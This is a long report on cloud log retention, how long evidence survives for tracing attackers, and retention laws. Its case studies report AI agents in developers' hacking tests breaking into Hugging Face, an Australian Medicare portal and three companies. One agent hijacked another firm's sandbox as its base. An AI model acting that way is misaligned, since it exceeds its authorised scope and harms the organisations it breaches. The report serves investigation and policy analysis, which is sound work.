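The table applies the window condition to harm discovered 3, 20, 45 and 120 days after it occurred. It assumes that preserving a record takes five days, as in the clinic's case, and that the customer launched the machine just before the harm.

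| Record | Default window | Day 3 (needed until day 8) | Day 20 (until day 25) | Day 45 (until day 50) | Day 120 (until day 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes events | 1 hour | No | No | No | No |
| Sign-in logs, free Microsoft Entra | 7 days | No | No | No | No |
| Sign-in logs, premium Entra | 30 days | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google flow logs, if switched on | 30 days | Yes | Yes | No | No |
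| AWS event history, Azure Activity Log | 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google Admin Activity log | 400 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Azure cost and usage data | At least 7 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The free Entra log still exists on day 3, but it will be deleted before a five-day wait is over. An account holder can keep the evidence by downloading the log that day, but an investigator who has to send a legal demand will probably lose it.

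By day 45, it is easier to identify the account than to work out what the machine did. All three clouds still have the launch entry, so an investigator with the instance number can name the account and the user who requested the machine. But any Google flow log on default settings has expired, and so have the sign-in records that might show a stolen password. By day 120, AWS and Azure have also deleted the launch entry from the standard log, so the billing records are what remain on those two clouds. This assumes that the provider can still match the IP address to an instance.

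Mandiant's median delay before discovery is 25 days when outsiders raise the alarm. Allowing five more days to preserve the logs brings the total to 30, so in about half of such cases a 30-day record of the intruder's arrival would expire before anyone could save it. With the same allowance, the median espionage case takes 127 days, 37 more than the 90 that AWS and Azure allow, and the average BRICKSTORM case takes 398, two days less than Google's 400.

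The victim's own logs have to last too, because tracing starts from the address and time they record. If the clinic had deleted its server logs after 14 days, the administrator would have had nothing to report to AWS. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post introducing Mandiant's findings, warns that organisations with standard 90-day retention can't see how intrusions lasting nearly 400 days began, and advises them to keep logs well beyond 90 days. His employer, Google Cloud, sells log storage and so gains from that advice, but the advice follows from those two durations.

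### Storm-0558 and the missing logs

When somebody signs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token that the service accepts as proof of identity. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major security incidents. The Board described the group as affiliated with China.

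The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, on 15 June 2023. It had bought a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its security staff had written a rule to flag unusual entries. They contacted Microsoft the next day. According to the Board, few if any other victims had paid for that log, and few organisations with the log studied it closely.

Microsoft published 15 May as the start of the intrusion. The Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because the published date reflected a standard 30-day retention window. That date is 31 days before the State Department first noticed anything, which is about where such a window would cut off. But it is also the day Storm-0558 set up the first server that investigators identified, so it may be right. Without the older logs, it's hard to tell whether the intrusion began that day or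 earlier.

Microsoft told the US Commerce Department, another victim, on 23 June that the group had taken data on 21 June. Logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Commerce wanted to check this itself, and Microsoft switched on the premium log for it, but the log recorded only what happened from then on. Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries because Commerce hadn't held the licence.

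Commerce learned of the intrusion 17 days after the access of 6 June, so even a 30-day log would have covered it. But the necessary log was optional for customers, and nobody had switched it on. The victims that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with also lacked this premium log, which made it harder to verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

Storm-0558 was working from a virtual server that it rented from a company in the United States. The US government served legal process on the company and obtained a copy of the server's disk on 21 June, five days after State had contacted Microsoft. The copy was better evidence than a log. It gave details of the group's attempts and later activity, and State used it to find another compromised account.

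Those five days match the figure assumed for P in the clinic's case, but the clinic's attacker had already given up the machine. Storm-0558 was still active, and it got into six more State accounts between 21 and 24 June. If State had noticed a month after the group left, the hosting company might have had only billing and sign-up records to hand over, and even those might not have identified the group. Microsoft identified Storm-0558 without customer records from the hosting company, by recognising servers and other infrastructure that it already associated with the group.

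The theft of the key is much harder to reconstruct. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and believes that the theft may go back to 2021, when Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the most probable explanation is that a system crashed in April 2021 and the crash dump (a saved copy of the program's memory) contained the key. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the engineer's account could reach it. Microsoft said that, because of its log retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence that the intruder had taken the file.

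On 12 March 2024, Microsoft corrected its public account to say that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It had told the Board in November 2023 that the account was inaccurate, and the Board criticised the company for leaving it uncorrected for another four months. The Board concluded that Microsoft doesn't know how or when the group obtained the key. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still working through the 46 hypotheses it had drawn up.

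Log retention limited this investigation, though it isn't clear by how much. The 2021 intrusion ended that August and Microsoft recognised the forged tokens on 26 June 2023, so access logs would have had to last at least 22 months. Logs that old might have shown somebody copying the key, or that nobody touched the files in question, which would have ruled out Microsoft's explanation much sooner. Once the logs had expired, Microsoft could neither confirm nor refute that explanation. Keeping them would still not have settled the matter if the key had been taken by a route that Microsoft didn't log.

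Critics attacked Microsoft for charging extra for the records customers needed to investigate a break-in, and SecurityWeek reported that the company had since announced plans in response. The Board recommended that all cloud providers adopt a minimum standard of audit logging, switched on by default at no additional charge. If Microsoft had logged mailbox access by default and kept the logs for even 30 days, Commerce could have checked the company's account of the intrusion for itself. Commerce probably would not have noticed the intrusion sooner, though, since State relied on an alert rule based on three years' experience of unusual mailbox access to detect it.

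### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that an AI agent (a system that takes many steps on its own towards a goal) had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's own monitoring detected the break-in. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the entry into Hugging Face's live systems to 11 July and the end of the agent's access to 13 July.

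Almost every default record in the table above would still have existed after a delay of about two days. Yet when Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which AI model had driven the attack. The operator's name became public on 20 July, a week after the company had cut the agent off.

Hugging Face could describe the attack in great detail. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Many of them came through a sandbox that the agent had hijacked at another company and used as its base. While driving the agent out, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agent's logs from that sandbox. They then matched the commands in those logs with entries in Hugging Face's own platform logs.

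The agent had spread its work over many short-lived sandboxes, so much of the evidence could have been lost within minutes. It survived because Hugging Face's staff reached the agent's base while the logs were still there, and because their own platform had recorded its side of the exchange. The 17,600 figure includes only the actions they recovered, so the real total may be higher.

Hugging Face's staff first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, apparently because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to an AI model they could run on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that they said would normally take days. If it had taken two weeks, other companies' records of the attack could have started to expire before the work was done.

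The account alone would not have shown who hijacked the sandbox. Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, hosted it for a customer. Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had left an access point open that let anyone on the internet run code there (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal's billing records would have led correctly to that customer, who was also a victim. To trace the hijacker, an investigator would have needed a record of who had connected to the sandbox.

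The operator, OpenAI, eventually made the link. It had been testing the hacking ability of its models, including an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual requests inside its research systems, but at first nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face.

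On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators examined files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside storage platform that the report doesn't name. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

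Those shared identifiers connected the two sides of the attack, as an address history and a billing record would in an ordinary trace. Each company had evidence of one side, and neither could see that the two sides matched until they compared their evidence. The server name alone might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI. The credentials made the connection quicker, since two secret strings are very unlikely to match by coincidence.

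OpenAI could also have found the problem earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July another alert led responders to an internal server that agents had taken over. The responders shut down the server, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

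The records were adequate in both episodes. When OpenAI's staff took the server offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage, so OpenAI could later determine to the minute when an agent first wrote a file there, on 20 April. That was 90 days before the alert of 19 July, so a record kept for 90 days would have been about to expire. Detection and judgement failed first, and then communication between the two companies delayed the identification by a few days.

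### Incidents found weeks or months later

The Hugging Face case prompted searches that found older incidents. OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing, covering "billions" of runs according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review found that in June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

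The table gives the dates in Australian time. Most come from government emails that ministers later released. The last two come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

| Date | Days since access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | Agent reaches the portal, between about 4 and 5 am |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
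| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency |
| 22 September | 95 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

Other accounts date the access to 18 June, because it was still the evening of the 18th in UTC.

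Suppose that Services Australia kept its server logs for 90 days. Staff who started saving the 19 June entries on 11 September and took five days would have finished on 16 September, one day before the entries were deleted. If they had waited to speak to OpenAI on 22 September before saving anything, the entries would have been gone for five days. The OpenAI employees who knew of the incident on 12 August had more than a month to send a short warning that would have protected those logs.

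According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's account, the company wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed report, but it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting is understandable because an early report may be wrong, as Microsoft's crash-dump explanation was. But a request to save the logs for one date doesn't require a finished explanation.

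OpenAI's records were still available 54 days later, so they weren't the obstacle. Neither side had noticed the access at the time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the Australian investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI had to search a very large number of runs, and it then took another 29 days to tell the agency. Its email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and reached the prime minister's office nine days after it arrived.

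After learning of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which a model had gone beyond the test and entered a real organisation's systems. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs (Fortune, 2026). No team could have read that many transcripts closely in a day or so, so software presumably picked out the ones worth reading.

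The earliest incident dated to April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. That was 85 to 114 days before Anthropic found it, depending on the day. Allowing five days to preserve it, a 90-day launch log would have been useful only if the incident had happened on April 30. Anthropic didn't need such a log because it already knew which machines and accounts were its own. It had kept the transcripts it needed to find out what its models had been doing.

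This reverses the usual cloud investigation, where the account is often still known long after the evidence of its activity has gone. AI developers have their own reasons to keep transcripts, such as scoring a test or studying a model's mistakes. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, a provider's billing data could still have shown that Anthropic was running machines in April, but not that one of its models had broken into another organisation.

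OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted to find the incidents, and they told the victims. A customer who had attacked the same organisations on purpose would have had no reason to search old transcripts or notify them. Discovery would then have depended on the victims. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not detected the activity, so D would still have been growing for those two.

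Victims whose own records have expired must rely on the operator's version of events, even if the operator's notice is honest. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, when the April incident was at least 88 days old. An organisation that kept logs for 90 days would have had at most two days to save its own record, and no time if the incident had happened before 28 April. IntelliNews reported that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

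## Laws that require logs to be kept, and laws that limit keeping them

In most of these cases, a company chose how long to keep the records. A law can set a minimum for R, the retention window, or give police a quick way to stop a deletion, which shortens P, the time it takes to get a record preserved. Neither measure shortens D, the discovery delay. In Europe, the courts also limit what a government may order companies to keep.

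### Who has to keep what

India has the broadest log-keeping duty. The government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The directions apply to companies in general and add duties for cloud providers. China has had a general log-keeping rule since June 2017, under its Cybersecurity Law. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets logging rules for federal agencies. Its 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, applied until May 2026, when OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) replaced it. The EU's AI Act has a logging rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

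| Rule | Who must keep records | Which records | How long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, system logs | Companies, service providers, data centres, government bodies | Logs of all their computer systems | Rolling 180 days | In India |
| India, customer register | Data centres; cloud, virtual-server and VPN providers | Customer's identity, dates of hire, addresses used | 5 years after the customer leaves | Not stated |
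| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Logs of network operation and security incidents | At least 6 months | Not stated in the log rule |
| US, M-21-31 (until May 2026) | Federal agencies | Logs of agency systems | 12 months active, then 18 months in slower storage | No fixed place |
| US, 2026 memorandum | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence systems | Logs of agency systems | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 1 year | No fixed place |
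| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | Events the system records as it runs | At least 6 months | Not stated |

Only the Indian register and the Chinese rule clearly require a cloud provider to keep records about its customers' use of its machines. The American and European rules apply mainly to the customer.

### India

CERT-In's 180-day rule requires organisations to enable logs as well as keep them, so it addresses the problem of logs that nobody switched on. Taken literally, it would make flow logs compulsory for Indian cloud customers, though the Directions don't list which logs count. A company relying on AWS's 90-day event history would presumably have to export it to reach 180 days. CERT-In later relaxed the location requirement, saying in its published FAQ that organisations could store logs abroad if they could produce them within a reasonable time.

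A customer who opened an account to attack someone has no reason to obey a logging rule. The register works better against such a person because the provider has to keep it. It must include each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the period and purpose of hire, and the email address, IP address and time of registration. Validation is meant to stop people from signing up with an invented name and a stolen card.

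The provider must also record "IPs allotted to / being used by the members". This record was missing in the clinic's case, and the five-year retention period is far longer than the 30 days assumed there. But the Directions don't explicitly require the times at which a customer held each address. If the register shows only that a customer used 203.0.113.40 at some point in a two-year hire, that address may match dozens of customers. Five years of assignments with times for one of the largest cloud regions would take up about 47 TB and cost about $1,400 a month at the storage costs assumed earlier.

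The Directions also require organisations to synchronise their clocks with government time servers or with servers that agree with them, which would make it easier to compare a victim's timestamps with a provider's. Singh (2022), writing for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, called this requirement and the 180-day rule overbroad and warned of serious repercussions. Singh wrote before the rules took effect, so the assessment describes expected harm.

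ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than keep the register. VPNs hide a user's internet address, and Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) pointed out that they often exist to protect anonymity. The large cloud companies stayed, and AWS opened a second group of Indian data centres in November 2022. A VPN company can serve Indian users from Singapore fairly easily, but many cloud customers want their machines nearby.

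The Directions were due to take effect on 27 June 2022. That month, after requests for more time, CERT-In (2022) extended the deadline to 25 September for small firms and for setting up ways to validate cloud customers. CERT-In doesn't appear to have published how many providers comply or how often the register has helped to identify an attacker.

### China

Chinese law requires network operators to monitor and record network operations and security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. "Network operators" include the owners and managers of networks as well as companies that provide services over them, so the law covers cloud providers and many of their customers. A separate rule requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in mainland China, which may determine where some of these logs are kept.

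In 2017, police in Chongqing, China, enforced the rule against a data-centre company that had failed to keep logs of its users' logins. They warned the company and gave it 15 days to comply.

Six months is about twice as long as AWS's event history and Azure's Activity Log keep records by default. If a Chinese provider's logs included address assignments, an investigator could trace the clinic's attacker until early September. But the law doesn't specify which logs are "relevant", so the investigator can't assume that a particular provider kept records linking addresses to accounts.

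### US federal agencies

M-21-31 applied to agencies as cloud customers. In a post on its public-sector blog, AWS told them to keep logs from the relevant AWS services for 30 months, including 12 months in storage they could access instantly.

OMB gave agencies two years to reach the highest of three levels in its logging requirements, but few did so in time. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked in 2023, only 3 of 23 agencies had reached that level, and 17 had not reached even the lowest. Agencies cited staff shortages and technical problems.

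OMB withdrew the memorandum on 22 May 2026, saying that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. OMB didn't publish the costs or a count of investigations that had used the older logs. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that agencies found long retention difficult, but weak evidence that the older logs were useless.

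The change has already shortened retention on at least one hosting platform, the government-run cloud.gov. It kept logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 in cold storage, according to *M-21-31 compliance*. Under its newer *Retention policy*, logs are searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12.

BRICKSTORM intrusions in Mandiant's caseload went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. An agency that keeps logs only for the new minimum period would have deleted the record of how an intrusion of that length began four weeks before discovering it, while an agency that kept logs for 30 months would still have had that record for more than a year after discovery. Agencies may keep logs longer than the minimum, and OMB has asked the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to recommend longer periods.

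The 2026 memorandum is also inconsistent. Its baseline requires logs to be searchable for six months, but its scoring table requires only three months at level 3, the highest level agencies must reach.

It is stricter about what agencies log. They must be able to determine who performed an operation, which addresses and ports communicated, and which files someone read, changed or destroyed. In a cloud account, they must therefore switch on records similar to the flow logs and data events that other customers can leave off. If an intruder hijacked an agency's account to attack the clinic, investigators might be able to establish up to a year later what the machine had done.

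No comparable general duty applies to American cloud companies, although the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that they verify the identity of foreign customers.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to record events automatically while they run. The company that develops the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

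The EU has postponed these duties through a package of amendments, and it adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

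The Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider", which is easy to confuse with a cloud provider. Suppose a recruitment firm buys screening software and runs it on rented GPUs. The developer and the firm have to keep the logs they control, which might show when the software assessed an applicant and what it recommended. To the cloud company, these logs are customer data that it normally can't read, and the Act's log rule doesn't require it to record which account rented which machine. It would have to keep logs under this rule only for a high-risk system that it developed or used itself.

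The rule also wouldn't cover the cases that are hardest to trace. It wouldn't apply to a program that guesses passwords, because that isn't a high-risk AI system under the Act. It wouldn't require a record of a training run on stolen medical scans either, because it covers only systems in use.

### What EU courts allow

From 2006, the EU's Data Retention Directive required member states to make telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The records included who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive in 2014. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament by González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026), the Court found that keeping everyone's data indiscriminately interfered disproportionately with privacy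 and data protection.

Since then, the Court has set different limits for different records and purposes, which Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) describe in a companion briefing, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*. A state may order general retention of traffic and location data to protect national security, but to fight serious crime it must target the retention, for example by place, period or group of people.

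The Court has become more permissive about IP addresses. Its 2024 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net II* concerned a French system for identifying people who infringe copyright online. The Court accepted that a state may require general retention of the IP addresses people connect from, even to investigate ordinary offences, if the rules prevent anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. To meet that condition, the addresses must be kept in "watertight" separation from other kinds of data. Legal scholars disagree about whether the judgment changed the Court's position or applies only to cases like the French one.

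This roughly matches the division between identifying an account and recording its activity. A record that a certain customer held 203.0.113.40 at 02:10 on 3 March identifies the customer. A flow log lists the addresses that the customer's machine contacted, so it is much closer to the traffic data that the Court protects more strictly. An EU government would therefore probably find it easier to make providers keep address assignments for a year than to make them keep flow logs.

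Separation could still hinder an investigator. The 2024 judgment allowed uses such as looking up one known address. But the search described earlier, for accounts that started a machine shortly before each of five attacks, combines several kinds of records about thousands of innocent customers. Rules written to prevent such combinations might prohibit that search.

In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, went further in an opinion on a Belgian law, arguing that strict separation could also justify general retention of other traffic and location data. He found that the Belgian law lacked such separation, according to the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes that the opinion doesn't bind the Court, and that Irish law has no explicit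 separation requirement either.

These cases are mainly about phone and internet companies. But in 2020 the Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bars states from making hosting services keep their users' personal data generally and indiscriminately. A law requiring this of cloud providers would therefore face similar objections.

### Storage limitation

The GDPR also limits what a company may keep by its own choice. Its "storage limitation" principle allows an organisation to keep data that identifies a person only for as long as its purposes require. The law sets no number of days, so a provider has to choose a period and be able to justify it, for example by the time it takes to discover fraud or settle a bill.

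An IP address can count as personal data when someone can link it to a person. Much of a cloud provider's data is about companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect, but sign-in records and the caller's IP address in an audit log often concern an individual employee. The Council, which represents the EU member states, wants to clarify when a person is identifiable, so what counts as personal data may change.

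The principle seems to allow long retention periods. Google keeps Admin Activity logs for 400 days, and Azure keeps cost data for at least seven years. But the principle also gives providers a reason to delete records they have no stated purpose for keeping, and a possible future complaint is a weak purpose unless the provider can show how often complaints occur. The GDPR accepts a legal duty as grounds for keeping data only if the duty comes from EU or member state law, so a provider couldn't rely on CERT-In's five-year rule to keep the records of its European customers.

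### The European proposals in 2026

The European Commission has considered replacing the annulled directive. It planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the end of June. According to González Vidal and Mildebrath's July briefing, the Commission had not published the assessment, and a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

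Most governments in the discussions favoured keeping data for around a year, and for at least six months. They considered covering a broad range of providers. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025) reported that a Council paper included cloud storage and VPN services among the possible targets. Microsoft wanted any duty limited to basic subscriber information and traffic data that providers already hold, with possible exemptions for companies that sell to other businesses. Such an exemption could exclude most of the cloud market.

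Evidence for the benefits of retention laws is limited. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police forces couldn't say in how many cases retained data had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal also cite an academic study, published in 2026, of 11 member states between 2000 and 2019. It found that crime fell only a year or more after a country introduced retention, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police caught more offenders. Such deterrence would do little to help an investigator trace a machine.

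In the Commission's 2011 evaluation, about 70% of the data police requested was no more than three months old at the first request, and about 90% was no more than six months old. These figures don't show how long police need data to be kept, because officers seldom ask for records they know have been deleted.

The German government has proposed its own bill rather than wait for the EU. It would require internet access providers to keep IP addresses and certain port numbers for three months. The bill was still before parliament as of 16 November 2026. *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from Piratenpartei Deutschland, which opposes the bill, cites police figures on about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. According to these figures, keeping addresses for 14 days would have linked about 85% of the cases to an internet connection, and keeping them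 for 26 days would have linked about 90%. The police and the government say that these results don't apply directly to other crimes.

The bill doesn't cover companies that rent out machines, but it could help to find the person behind an account. Suppose the launch entry in the clinic's case shows that the attacker requested the machine from a home connection in Germany. The investigator gets that address on day 29 and reaches the internet provider five days later, on 6 April. A 14-day record would have expired on 17 March and a 26-day record on 29 March, while a three-month record would last until early June. If many subscribers shared the address, the port numbers in the internet provider's record would help only if the cloud provider had also logged the port.

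### Preservation requests

Opponents of blanket retention usually propose a "quick freeze", a request to preserve data that is made only once there is a suspicion. European Digital Rights, a network of privacy groups, argues that these requests and the data companies already keep for business reasons give police enough information.

The United States relies on this approach. Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code, a government agency can require a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve records it holds for 90 days while the agency obtains a court order or other legal process. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days, and no judge has to approve it. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (2021) that copying the contents of an account in this way without suspicion can be an unconstitutional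 seizure.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets an authority in one member state order a service provider operating in another to preserve or hand over data. Previously, police had to go through the authorities in the other country. The regulation covers services that store or process data for their users, including cloud hosting. A preservation order lasts 60 days, and the authority can extend it by 30. It stays in force beyond that if the authority confirms that it has requested the data. Providers normally have 10 days to hand over data, or 8 hours in an emergency.

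Neither law requires a provider to have kept anything. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warned in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests reach them.

The clinic's administrator can't issue such an order herself and has to go to the police. The attack was on 3 March, and she discovered it on 27 March. The table shows what would be left, under the retention windows assumed for this case, if the order reached the provider on each of three dates.

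| Record | Last day | Order on 28 March | Order on 10 April | Order on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's flow log (14 days) | 17 March | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Address assignments (30 days) | 2 April | Saved | Gone | Gone |
| Audit log (60 days) | 2 May | Saved | Saved | Gone |
| Billing record (400 days) | April of the next year | Saved | Saved | Saved |

An American request served on 28 March would protect the first day's records until 26 June, or 24 September if renewed. An EU order would last until 27 May, or 26 June if extended. An order served on 10 April would be just as valid, but the provider could no longer trace the address to an instance, so it would be preserving audit and billing records without knowing whose to look for.

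No order on any of these dates could have saved the flow log, because it had expired ten days before the administrator read her own logs. A request under section 2703(f) covers only records that already exist, so it doesn't require a provider to start logging a machine's later activity.

A quick freeze works better for cloud accounts than for many other records. The large cloud providers already keep launch entries for 90 to 400 days and often keep billing data for years, so police usually have time to act. Internet access providers may keep address assignments for much shorter periods, which is why the German government wants a minimum retention period.

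## Proposals to keep records of large AI jobs

The retention laws described so far apply regardless of how much computing a customer uses. India's register, for example, covers both a customer who rents one small server for an hour and one who rents 10,000 AI accelerators for a month. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed rules for the largest AI workloads. These proposals were mainly meant to monitor AI development as it happens, so how much each would help trace a past workload depends on what records it would leave.

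### Identity checks for the largest customers

Under "know your customer" rules, banks must identify their customers, find out who owns a client company, and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out AI computing.

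The duty would apply only to customers above a threshold, measured in total operations (the individual calculations a chip performs). Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the number used to train models like GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

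Providers bill for each chip by the hour, so they can estimate how many operations a customer has run without seeing any code or data. Because the total builds up over time, the proposal includes warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect this to be rare, since orders of that size usually go through a sales team.

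For each such customer, the provider would record the company's registration details, directors and senior managers. It would also record the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, including their home addresses and dates of birth. The customer would state what the computing was for, and the provider would watch for usage that didn't fit, such as training by a customer who had said it would only serve a model. The provider would report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile.

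The provider would also keep a record each time it supplied or refused computing above the threshold. If a model trained on stolen data turned up a year later, the refusal records might help an investigator identify a company that had been turned away and then trained the model elsewhere. But Egan and Heim's list of requirements gives no retention period, so it's unclear whether those records would still exist by then.

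### Providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues want legislation requiring providers to keep relevant records, partly because a developer who breaks the law may not keep adequate records of its own. The requirements would also cover providers' own AI work, so a technology company couldn't escape them by calling a training run "internal" use. The requirements would apply to domestic customers too, since a dangerous model could come from an American company as easily as from a foreign one.

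In most cases the provider would keep the records and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. Regulators could ask for high-level usage figures, but the details would stay confidential unless an enforcement action or court case required them. Regulators might require providers to report very large training runs without waiting for a request. The paper's section on record keeping doesn't propose a retention period.

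A provider can estimate a customer's operations by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the hours rented and an assumed level of use. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips 90 days at 34% of their top speed. The earlier calculation assumed that each GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and came to about 32,000 GPUs over the same period. A customer could be above the threshold on one estimate and below it on the other. Providers should therefore keep records of the chip type and hours as well as the calculated total, so that an investigator can redo the calculation.

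### The US Commerce Department's proposal

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), a draft regulation from the US Department of Commerce, would apply to US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. These companies would also have to make their foreign resellers follow its identity rules.

Providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, including those on free trials. They would record the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, as well as the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account and the date and time of each access. The draft requires them to keep these records for at least two years after the account is closed or last accessed. The Department reasoned that law enforcement needs time to obtain the information if it suspects an account of hosting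 malicious activity.

If the clinic's attacker were a foreign customer who last used the account on 3 March, the provider would have to keep the payment details and login addresses for at least two years after that date.

But the draft covers only the addresses customers connect from, not the addresses the provider assigns to their machines. The clinic reported an assigned address, 203.0.113.40. If the provider had already deleted its history of address assignments, it could not tell which of its foreign customers had held that address, despite having detailed files on them. India's register includes assigned addresses.

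The identity rules also wouldn't apply to an account whose owners were all American. If an intruder had hijacked an American company's account to attack the clinic, the draft would have required no extra records.

A separate clause would require a provider to tell the Department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training, or could be training, a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such training, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to tell the US provider, and the provider would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

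Each report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protects the trained model. The draft leaves the exact technical threshold to later notices. The 2023 executive order that this clause is based on set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

Such a report would give investigators a link between an account and a description of its work, and the government would hold a copy even if the provider later deleted its own. But the report would describe what the customer planned to do, and the provider wouldn't have to report at the end of the run what the customer had actually done. It would only have to correct a report that was inaccurate when filed and answer any follow-up questions. The clause sets deadlines for filing but no retention period.

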